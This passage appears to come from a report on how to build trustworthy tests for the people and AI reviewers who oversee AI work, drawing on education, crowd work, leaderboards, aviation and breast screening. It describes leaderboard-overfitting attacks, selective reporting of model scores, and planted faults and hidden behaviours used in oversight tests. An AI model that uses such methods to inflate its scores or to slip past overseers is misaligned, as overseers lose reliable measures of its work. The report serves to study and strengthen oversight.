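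AI developers can make the comparison on a larger scale, because a model can answer any number of items. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a fresh set of school mathematics problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8k. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that models in the Phi and Mistral families had up to 13% lower accuracy on the fresh problems.

### Audit items inside the test

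Fresh items of the usual kind can show whether test-takers remembered answers, but not whether they learned tricks that work on every item of that kind. A separate test like NAEP can show both, but Koretz and Béguin point out that a suitable one may not exist, that its scores are generally on a different scale, and that pupils may not try hard on a test without consequences. They propose building audit items into the live test. These test the same subject as the ordinary items but avoid whatever is predictable about them.

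Some audit items change the style and keep the content. If a mathematics test always shows straight-line graphs with a positive slope and intercept, an audit item might show one that slopes down. Others cover content that the test usually leaves out, to catch teachers who have stopped teaching it. If a test of code reviewers always uses wrong operators as its seeded faults, a style audit item might have a wrong operator in code written in an unfamiliar programming language, and a content audit item might have code that is missing a security check.

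Choosing when to add audit items involves a tradeoff. If they are in the test from the start, the builder can measure the gap between scores on audit and ordinary items before anyone has prepared, and treat any later widening as a sign of inflation. But nobody knows yet which regularities coaches will exploit, and takers have as long to study the audit items as the rest. A builder who waits a few years can design audit items to detect tricks already in use, but no longer knows what the gap would have been without those tricks. The early inflation, which is often the largest, may then go unmeasured.

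Koretz and Béguin suggest several ways around this. The builder can try out several sets of audit items at the start and use them in turn, or combine an early set with a later one. If people outside the testing system take both ordinary and audit items and make a real effort, their scores show how the two kinds of item compare without preparation. Failing that, the builder can check whether the gap between the two is larger in schools whose scores have risen fastest.

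The first three trials, in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), used mathematics tests in three grades where earlier research had found inflation. In many comparisons, the audit items worked as expected. The gap was related to school poverty and to whether pupils had scored just below the pass mark the year before, both of which earlier studies had linked to test preparation. Several other comparisons found nothing, so a small gap on audit items is weak evidence that scores are sound.

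Making the entire test unpredictable would be more thorough, but Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical because it would require many new tasks and make scores hard to link from year to year. They also expect resistance to audit items. Everyone in a school accountability system benefits from rising scores, and an audit can only confirm the gains or show that they are smaller. A company whose training department reports reviewers' progress has the same conflict of interest, which is a reason to have someone outside that department write the audit items.

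### Gold questions in crowd work

Platforms that pay online workers to label data check each worker's accuracy by hiding gold questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary tasks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who labels 400 pictures would get 20. The paper also examines visible gold, which gives workers feedback as they go and so serves as training.

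Workers can quickly identify most of the gold questions in a small pool. If each worker gets 20 random questions from a pool of 100, ten workers who compare notes will together have seen about 89% of it. They don't need the answers, because when most ordinary tasks go to only one or two workers, a question that many of them have seen is probably a check, and they can save their effort for it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that workers flag repeated gold questions, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), on data for training language models, cites collusion between workers as a known weakness. Covert tests of overseers have the same weakness, because a case that several colleagues remember stands out even if nobody knows what was wrong with it.

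Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that rotates the questions automatically. It picks new gold questions from ordinary tasks based on workers' answers and accuracy, and removes old or overly subjective questions. This takes much less work than writing items by hand, but if the correct answer comes from agreement between workers, the pool will lack questions about faults that nearly everyone misses. Participants in the coding-agent experiment, for example, could easily have voted that the faulty room-booking code was sound.

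In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed another approach, generating gold questions with a program. People study workers' mistakes and decide how to alter cases whose answers are known, and the program makes the alterations. This supplies as many new questions as anyone wants, but they all come from the same few kinds of alteration.

### Learning the generator

In October 1993, ETS included experimental "pattern identification" questions in the GRE. An employee at Kaplan worked out how to answer them without the problem-solving skills they were meant to test, and ETS withdrew the questions after Kaplan demonstrated the method. New questions of the same type would not have helped, because the method did not depend on having seen any particular question.

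School tests have similar weaknesses. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for a Massachusetts test that tells pupils to rely on the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 in right-triangle questions, because the answers are nearly always whole numbers. This works on new questions as well as old ones. They also describe research in which Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless used GRE questions and found that close variants of an item, with the same mathematics and style, were generally easier than items with the same mathematics but a different style.

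Test builders often produce close variants on purpose, because similar forms are easier to equate and templates save work. The similarity that makes scores comparable across forms also makes the test easier to learn. If an airport replaces its threat images every year but gets the new ones from the same source, screeners can still learn the patterns common to that source's images.

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam for language models that is meant to prevent this kind of learning. Developers would submit a fixed version of their model before anyone outside a small committee had seen the problems, and even the types of task would be secret. The organisers would run every model under the same conditions and then publish everything. Problems would come from an open call, and people who contributed them could not normally enter a model in the same round. The secrecy about task types distinguishes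 the proposal from ordinary rotation, because developers can still tune their models for a private test if they know its format. It also makes the test harder to repeat, because results from two rounds with different kinds of task do not meet the requirements for equating.

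## Repeated tuning against a sealed test

Sealed items can leak even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a company tries a new way of training its reviewers, checks their average score on the sealed pool, adjusts the method and checks again. Each time, it keeps what scored well on these particular items, so the final method partly fits the items' quirks. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because each new analysis of the data depends on the results of earlier ones.

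### Picking the best of many variants

Choosing the highest scorer from several candidates inflates its score, even if nobody adjusts the candidates. Suppose a company tests ten prompts for an AI reviewer on 100 sealed items, and each prompt would get 70% of judgments right in the long run. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 77% on average, then fall back to 70% on fresh items.

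The table shows the average inflation of the winner's score, in points.

| Variants tried | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 2.7 |

Similar variants get many of the same items wrong, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a median correlation of 0.71 within families of closely related language models, which would cut the inflation almost in half.

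AI companies have been able to select in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the site. To measure the benefit of testing several versions, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may have been a real difference in quality.

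### Questions fixed in advance and adaptive questions

If the company writes down all its variants before seeing any score, the largest error in the scores grows slowly with the number of variants. For k variants and n items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), so the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). With 1,000 items, the margin of error that covers every variant at 95% confidence is 4.3 points for one variant, 6.4 points for 100, and 8.0 points for 10,000.

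If each variant depends on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that with plain averages, the number of items needed can then rise in proportion to the number of questions. To see why, suppose the company learns only whether each variant did better or worse than the last. After k answers, it could have taken any of 2^k paths, each ending in a different method, and the error bound has to cover them all. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula turns log k into a multiple of k.

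*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this rate. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by taking the most common answer to each item. With 100 sheets and 100 two-choice items, the combined sheet would score roughly 70% on those items and 50% on any others. With 4,000 items, it would score only about 54% on the items tested. A trainer who keeps only the small changes that raised the sealed score is also adding up lucky results.

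### The reusable holdout

The textbook remedy is to use fresh items for every question, but dividing 500 sealed items among ten questions leaves only 50 for each. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use the same items many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the designer and the sealed set:

1. The designer asks for the average score of some method.
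2. The program calculates the average on the practice set and on the sealed set.
3. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the program reports the practice average.
5. If the difference is above it, the program reports the sealed average with some noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
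6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If a method averages 74% on the practice set and 72% on the sealed set, the designer will normally see 74% and learn only that the two averages are close. If it averages 85% and 75%, the designer might see 75.6%, which is the sealed average plus some noise, and the answer uses up one unit. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. Here it prevents the designer from working out how the method did on individual items. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of sealed items, as long as the number of questions that reveal a large gap grows more slowly than the square of the number of items.

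The researchers first tested the method on data with no pattern to find. The training set and the holdout set each had 10,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time in the long run. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout set, and combined them in a simple vote. With 500 attributes, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. When the analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points, the false gain disappeared, though reported accuracy could still be off by up to the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both experiments show that the method can work at this size, but they don't show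 that the guarantee applied, because they used less noise than the proof requires.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, is simpler and needs no random noise. It is meant for competitions, where people mainly need to know the best score so far. When a new entry beats the best published score by more than a set step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. With a step of 5 points and a best score of 70%, an entry that scores 74% gets "70%" back, and one that scores 79% gets "80%". Scores can rise by a full step only a limited number of times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of published scores than if the organiser published every result. The error therefore grows no faster than the cube root of (log(kn)/n).

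Another version sets the step automatically by requiring an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two entries' scores. If the entries are two reviewers who disagree on 20 of 100 items, that standard error is about 4.5 points.

In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the attack with random answers badly distorted the scores on an ordinary leaderboard but barely affected those on the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. The ordinary leaderboard had overfitted very little, and the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking.

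The protection weakens if one participant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. So if five trainers at a company share their sealed results, the query limit has to apply to the whole programme rather than to each trainer separately.

### Evidence from ImageNet and language-model leaderboards

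Researchers have long worried about reusing test sets, and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluating language technology, includes it among the field's recurring concerns. The best-known attempt to measure the damage, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), found little. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing image classifiers on the same photographs from the ImageNet collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images from the same source, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

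Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than the earlier ones. They should have lost the most if developers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old images.

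Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. Online workers had judged whether each image matched its label. When the researchers picked the images that the most workers had accepted, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test, instead of 12 points lower. But they concede they can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's new score by about the same amount.

Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that final scores on unused data in Kaggle competitions frequently revealed significant overfitting. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that a later analysis of over one hundred competitions found little sign of severe overfitting. This may be because developers react only to clear improvements, and so follow the Ladder without intending to, or because their models are too similar to fit the test's quirks in very different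 ways.

Allouah and Duchi question whether the first explanation still holds for language models, which developers compare on many tasks at once. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best for someone who cares mostly about mathematics, so there are many more records to report. With k submissions, if users can weight the criteria as they like, the number of test items needed can grow with √k instead of log k once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

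They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random. After up to 32,768 such submissions, they combined the successful ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the combined program came first on the reused items in 48.5% of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every program that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95.2%. The combined program never came first on the held-out items. The attack was deliberate, and the researchers leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

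Many leaderboard differences are too small to trust even when the test hasn't been reused. Yang and Chen examined 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before allowing for hidden versions. One of the three exceptions was the top model's lead. That lead would have remained convincing if the developer had tried 13 to 17 other versions with scores correlated at 0.42 to 0.56, but not if it had tried 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. These calculations assume that the developer fixed the list of versions in advance, so they don't cover versions designed in response to earlier scores.

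### Why oversight tests are harder to protect

An oversight test usually has tens of items, while the successful demonstrations used thousands. For Thresholdout to answer 20 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five, the researchers' theorem would require more than five million sealed items. The researchers don't intend the theorem's constants for practical use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 items. But at 50 items, chance alone moves a score of 75% by about 6 points. Even if the practice average were exact, a threshold of 4 points would use up budget on about half of all questions when nothing was wrong.

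Thresholdout also works best when practice and sealed averages normally agree. People who have trained on the practice pool remember its items, so their two averages normally differ, and almost every question would use up a unit of the budget. A company could replace the practice pool with a third set of items, since the proof holds for any first estimate, but it would have to write those items too.

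The theory also assumes that designers learn nothing about the sealed set except the reported numbers. An AI reviewer can take a test without remembering it, but a human reviewer may tell the trainer about a memorable item. Rotation reduces this kind of leak, but the Ladder and Thresholdout do not. Their guarantees also cover only new items from the same generator, so a score they protect can still be a poor guide to performance on real faults.

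Oversight tests also have several criteria. A company that looks at the hit rate for each of six kinds of fault, plus the false alarm rate, has seven chances to find an apparent improvement. But a small programme that compares five training methods a year uses the test too rarely to be in much danger from anything like the random-answer attack. Its main problem is the ordinary inflation from picking the best of five, which can reach 7.5 points on a 50-item test.

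### Coarse reports, a query log and a fixed budget

The simplest protection is to report only whether a method passed. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes answering each question about the sealed set with a yes or no, and stopping after a few passes. A designer who hears only "fail" learns very little. If testing stops at the first pass, each new method can only come after an unbroken run of failures, so the error grows with log k again, even though each method depends on the last result.

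Suppose the current training method produces 70% correct judgments, and a new method passes if an AI reviewer trained with it gets at least 40 of 50 sealed items right. A method no better than the current one has an 8% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries five such methods and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 34%. Raising the pass mark to 42 lowers these figures to 2% and 9%, but then a method that really produces 80% correct judgments passes only 31% of the time. With 200 items and a pass mark of 154, the chance of a false pass for each method is still about 2%, and the better method passes about 87% of the time.

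The query log records every use of the sealed set, including the date, the method tested, the result reported and any decision that followed. It must include the methods the company abandoned, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a winner was the best of two or the best of twenty. Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena, which would publish every score with no option to withdraw it and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tried, though they note that a declared number doesn't prove that the developer fixed the list of candidates in advance.

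The budget is the number of times the company may query the sealed test, across the whole programme, before retiring its items to the practice pool. The company has to set the budget before the first test because the pass mark depends on it. In the 50-item example, a pass mark of 42 is reasonable for five queries, but with twenty queries the chance of at least one false pass would be 31%.

A pass also doesn't show how good the chosen method is, and the method's score on the sealed items is likely to be too high because the company selected it for passing. Nakkiran and Błasiok therefore suggest keeping a second small set for the final score. The company can use that set only after choosing a method. If it compares two finalists on the second set and reports the better score, that score will be inflated too.

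## Simulator fidelity and transfer to real cases

An overseer's score on the sealed items applies only to cases from one item generator, even if nobody has leaked or overused the items. Whether the skill carries over to real work depends partly on fidelity, which is how closely a simulated case matches the real one in ways that matter for the skill. Some of the most direct evidence comes from airline pilots and from radiologists who read breast X-rays.

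### Physical and functional fidelity

A simulation has physical fidelity if it looks, sounds and feels like the real task, and functional fidelity if people have to notice the same things and make the same decisions. A code-review exercise can use real code in the company's own editor and still have low functional fidelity, for example if reviewers know that one of four highlighted lines contains a bug. Printed code without hints looks less realistic but has higher functional fidelity, because reviewers have to work out where to look and whether there is anything to find, as they do in real work.

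A simulator's appearance matters when the skill depends on it. A radiologist can't learn to see faint specks of calcium on a blurry image, and an airport screener may learn to spot threat images only by noticing that they look pasted in.

An artificial cue of this kind harms both training and measurement. Suppose a program seeds faults in code and, in 80% of the faulty items, also deletes the comment next to the changed line. At first, a reviewer catches 60% of faults by reading the logic, both on the test and in real work. After a month of practice, the reviewer looks for missing comments and reads the logic less carefully, catching every fault with a missing comment but only half of the others. The reviewer's hit rate rises to 80 + 10 = 90% on the test but falls to 50% in real work, where the cue is absent.

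This test rewards the same habit that the training taught, so a 10-point loss of skill looks like a 30-point gain. A test would normally expose bad training, but here only cases from another source would.

### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Aviation researchers measure how useful a simulator is by how much training in the real aircraft it saves. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

TER = (C − E) / S,

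where C is the number of hours in the aircraft that pilots need to reach a set standard without simulator training, E is the number they need after simulator training, and S is the number of hours they spent in the simulator. If pilots normally need 10 hours in the aircraft, but only 7 after 5 hours in the simulator, the ratio is (10 − 7) / 5 = 0.6. Each simulator hour has saved 36 minutes of flying.

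The first simulator hours usually save the most flying time. If another 5 hours in the simulator reduce the flying time from 7 hours to 6, the ratio of flight hours saved to extra simulator hours is only 0.2. The extra hours still save money if a simulator hour costs a tenth as much as a flight hour, because any ratio above 0.1 is then enough.

A company could calculate the same ratio for its reviewers. Suppose new reviewers need 60 supervised real cases to reach the required standard, but only 40 if they first practise on 100 items. The ratio is 0.2 supervised cases saved per item. If another group practises on 100 items with missing comments and then needs 65 supervised cases, the ratio is −0.05, so the practice has done harm. The formula doesn't use scores on the practice items, so inflated scores can't affect it. But the company needs an untrained group for comparison and real cases with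 known answers, which are slow to collect when faults are rare.

### Predictable drills and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators that reproduce the cockpit in detail. In 2013, NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of how well this practice carries over. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a high-fidelity 747 simulator, first presenting them as they appear in training. All 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the research. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made serious mistakes.

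The simulator was equally realistic both times, so physical fidelity can't explain the difference. In the familiar drills, pilots knew what was coming and when, and only had to carry out the response. Geven said that drills leave out practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms, a skill people have to learn. An oversight test in which every item has the same kind of fault also leaves out this practice.

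Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found a similar weakness in 20 airline pilots, who recovered less well from an aerodynamic stall when it surprised them than when they expected it. In 2018, most of the same team published an experiment on whether a different kind of practice would help.

The 2018 experiment also had 20 airline pilots, 10 in each of two groups. The team assigned them largely at random but moved a few to balance experience. The simulator matched no real aircraft, because its cockpit looked like a jet airliner's but it flew like a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engine propeller plane. Each pilot practised 14 short flights with a failed engine or a failed rudder, the control surface that turns the nose left or right. An engine failure on one side makes the plane turn and roll, and below about 80 knots the controls can no longer counter the effect of full power on the other side.

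The predictable group repeated the same flights in blocks and knew in advance which failure to expect and how to respond. The varied group practised the same failures in mixed order, and the team changed the timing of the failure, the side it affected, the wind and the visibility. Before the first flight in each pair, the team told these pilots only that something would go wrong. They learned what the failure had been and how to respond before the second flight. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

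The varied group did worse during practice. Its pilots took longer to name the rudder failure correctly, and longer with the engine failure the first time it came up in level flight. An instructor who compared the two methods by these times would have chosen the predictable one. But the times partly measured what the pilots already knew, since the predictable group didn't have to work out what had failed.

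In the main test, pilots took off from a different airport and had to fly a circuit and land. The right engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Practice had covered each failure separately, but not how to land with both. Nine of the 10 pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with 2 of 10 in the predictable group. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse. By the time the plane slowed to 80 knots, the varied group averaged 19% of full throttle and the predictable group 56%.

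The team also checked other explanations. The groups did about equally well in a separate surprise test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither had practised, so the varied group had probably learned how uneven engine power affects a plane, not just how to stay calm when surprised. The groups' basic flying skills didn't differ significantly either.

The difference between 9 and 2 successful landings is large but imprecise, because with 10 pilots per group its 95% range is about 27 to 86 percentage points. Practice was too short to make anyone proficient, and the test followed soon after, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Three pilots in the varied group had lost control of the roll during practice and may have learned from that, though the difference remained significant without them. The experiment changed variety and predictability together, so it can't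 show which mattered more. Because the test used the same simulator as the practice, it measured transfer to a new situation, not to a real aircraft.

European rules now require pilot training to cover surprise. For *Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, researchers taught 40 volunteer pilots from the airline KLM a simple technique for dealing with unexpected events. The pilots then got better at gathering information after such an event, and classroom teaching with simulator practice worked better than classroom teaching alone. These researchers too measured the improvement in simulators, and they thought pilots would need more repetition for it to last.

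These experiments suggest that overseers should practise on a mix of fault types and sound cases, without being told what to look for. Their scores will probably be lower during such practice, and a training department may mistake this for failure.

### Inserted and natural bugs in code

Seeded faults in AI-written work raise the same problem. OpenAI researchers encountered it when they trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and wrote an explanation of each. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this rule.

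The researchers tested critics on both inserted and natural bugs. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier human rater had marked down for a clear problem. These bugs were easier for people to catch and less severe than the inserted ones. But the set excluded every bug the first rater had missed, so natural bugs in general may be harder to catch. Neither set represented the natural bugs that people tend to overlook, which are the ones an organisation most needs its overseers to catch.

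CriticGPT, a bug-finding tool, was trained mostly on data containing inserted bugs, and for most of the project the team judged its progress mainly by how many inserted bugs it caught. Its improvement over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without an extra search step that produced longer critiques, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, though ChatGPT had also received more training.

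The inserted bugs were still valuable for training. CriticGPT did better on both kinds of bug than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both kinds, according to automated evaluations. The researchers suspect this was because people often disagree about which of two critiques is better, but agree much more when they know which bug the critique should mention. Artificial faults can therefore be the best training material available even when scores on them are misleading.

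Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural bugs. This gap is in the expected direction, but part of it may be because people write better critiques of the natural bugs, which are easier.

There was also some evidence of transfer to quite different work. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating indicated. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of answers rated flawless by a similar amount. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only cases that CriticGPT had picked out, and its critiques may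 have swayed the contractors.

To check for obvious giveaways, the team trained other models to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, but accuracy improved with model size. A crude cue like a double space is therefore unlikely, but there may be subtler regularities that a larger model, or a reviewer with months of practice, could learn.

The experiment used short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues said that it did not represent the AI agents they expected in future. They suggested training models to insert bugs, which might look more like the models' own mistakes. By 2026, oversight tests had moved on to coding agents, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and researchers were planting entire hidden behaviours in models. But the faults in those tests are still deliberate, so it is still unclear how closely they resemble natural ones.

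Tests for people who oversee AI can't rely on old bugs from human programmers. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that bugs in AI-written code generally differ from human ones. The main exceptions were misunderstanding the task and forgetting unusual cases, which programmers found harder to diagnose and fix. Even a collection of real AI bugs will go out of date, because newer models make different mistakes.

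### Radiologists' test scores and their work in the clinic

Breast screening offers a rare chance to compare test scores with real work on a large scale. The Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening scheme (PERFORMS) sends UK readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) sets of 60 difficult cases, of which typically about a third show cancer. Readers decide which women they would recall for further examination, and get the answers with expert comments at the end. The scheme therefore trains readers and identifies those who may need help.

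Clinical records accumulate too slowly for this purpose. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training for screening readers, reports about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries, so collecting enough data on one reader can take years.

*The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared 536 readers' results on the PERFORMS test with their work in the English screening programme. The number of cancers a reader missed on the test correlated at 0.23 with the rate of cancers they missed in practice but a second reader caught. The researchers conclude that the test "accurately reflects" real performance, but a correlation of 0.23 means test results explained only about 5% of the variance in that rate between readers.

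In an earlier abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* (2018), Chen, Dong and colleagues likewise described a rank correlation of 0.141 as strong. The correlation was between readers' test results and the share of their recalls that turned out to be cancer. If no scores are tied, a correlation of this size means that, in a pair of readers, the one with the better test result also has the better clinical result about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance.

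The true relationship is probably stronger, because clinical results are noisy too. A comparison of 452 readers, published by the same group in 2020, found correlations of 0.18 for the cancer detection rate and 0.15 for the recall rate. Each reader had been the first to examine at least 4,500 mammograms over three years. At 7.8 detected cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would find about 35 cancers in 4,500 mammograms, and chance alone would give that reader's detection rate a standard error of 1.3 per 1,000. The actual rates had a standard deviation of 1.55 per 1,000, so much of the variation among readers near the 4,500 minimum was chance, which no test could predict.

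The 56 readers flagged for unusually poor PERFORMS results detected an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. But the groups overlapped considerably. If detection rates are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen flagged reader would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 37% of the time. A poor test result is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but it doesn't prove that the work is bad.

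How well test scores match clinical performance may depend on the mix of cases in the test. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave each of 83 US radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them took a fifth set about two years later. The sets had either 15 or 30 cancers, which were harder to see in some sets than in others. The correlation between test sensitivity (the hit rate) and clinical sensitivity was 0.46 on sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, but close to zero on sets with 30 cancers.

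This suggests that fewer and harder faults make a better test. But the 95% range for the 0.46 is wide, from 0.16 to 0.69, and clinical sensitivity in the main comparison was estimated from an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. A test with fewer cancers also measures each person's hit rate less precisely, so the result is more surprising and there is more reason to try to replicate it.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tested 10 expert readers on 200 mammograms that each had already read in practice. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the original decisions and the test decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could also see the woman's earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they couldn't. Five other experts took the same test twice, and agreement between their two attempts was 0.77, so agreement between practice and test was not far below the most one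 could expect. The drop without earlier images reflects lower functional fidelity, since comparing images over time is part of the job.

Sensitivity tended to be higher on the test than in the clinic, though not significantly. How the researchers selected cases may explain some of the difference. They aimed to include as many cancers the reader had missed as cancers the reader had caught, although misses are much rarer in practice. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, and readers would catch them on a second look even if being tested had no effect.

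It is harder to establish whether practice on test sets improves clinical work. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after the year of their first test set. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). This comparison had no untrained group, though the researchers cite their earlier work in which readers with test-set training improved relative to others.

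The readers who improved had a median hit rate of 92.5% on the test and a false alarm rate of 33.5%, compared with 85% and 17% for the others. These rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and 2.0, so the two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from normal cases, and the readers who improved were more willing to flag a case as cancer. They had also started with a lower detection rate, which left them more room to improve, both through learning and by chance.

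Training can also target false alarms. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional case set to teach readers which features do not require a recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, compared the test results of 317 readers before and after the set and reported a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. Fewer recalls are an improvement only if readers still find the same cancers, so such a set also needs a check on the hit rate.

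### How common faults are

Faults are far more common in nearly every oversight test than in the real job, which affects how far anyone can trust an overseer's flags, even if the overseer behaves the same way in both. Suppose an overseer has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, which is a d′ of 2. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Share of cases with a fault | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
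|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 80 | 84% |
| 10% | 84 | 144 | 37% |
| 1% | 8 | 158 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 160 | 0.5% |

The readers in the 2020 PERFORMS comparison show the same contrast. About 73% of the cases they recalled on the test sets were cancers, compared with about 15% in the clinic, where they recalled 5.3% of women.

People also tend to change how readily they flag. In signal detection theory, an overseer flags a case when the evidence for a fault passes some threshold. If sound cases have an average evidence of 0, faulty ones have an average of d′, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

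x = d′/2 + ln(β) / d′, with β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the share of cases that are faulty. On a test where half the items are faulty and every mistake costs one point, β is 1 and the threshold is 1, which gives the hit rate of 84% above. Now suppose that 1% of real cases are faulty and a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold rises to 1.8, the hit rate falls to 58%, and the false alarm rate falls to 3.6%. If only 0.1% of cases are faulty, the best hit rate is 17%. The overseer's d′ is 2 throughout, so the test measured the skill correctly but greatly overstated how many real faults the overseer would catch.

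Real overseers don't calculate a threshold for reporting a fault, and it is uncertain how far they shift it when faults are rarer. Researchers on breast screening list the rarity of cancer among the reasons readers miss visible tumours. But Miglioretti and colleagues found almost the same sensitivity in test readings (72% to 83%) as in the original clinical readings of the same mammograms (73% to 83%). Other radiologists had made most of the clinical readings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test setting. In the coding-agent experiment, participants rarely fixed silent defects that followed a correct task, which fits the idea that people look less hard when they don't expect a fault.

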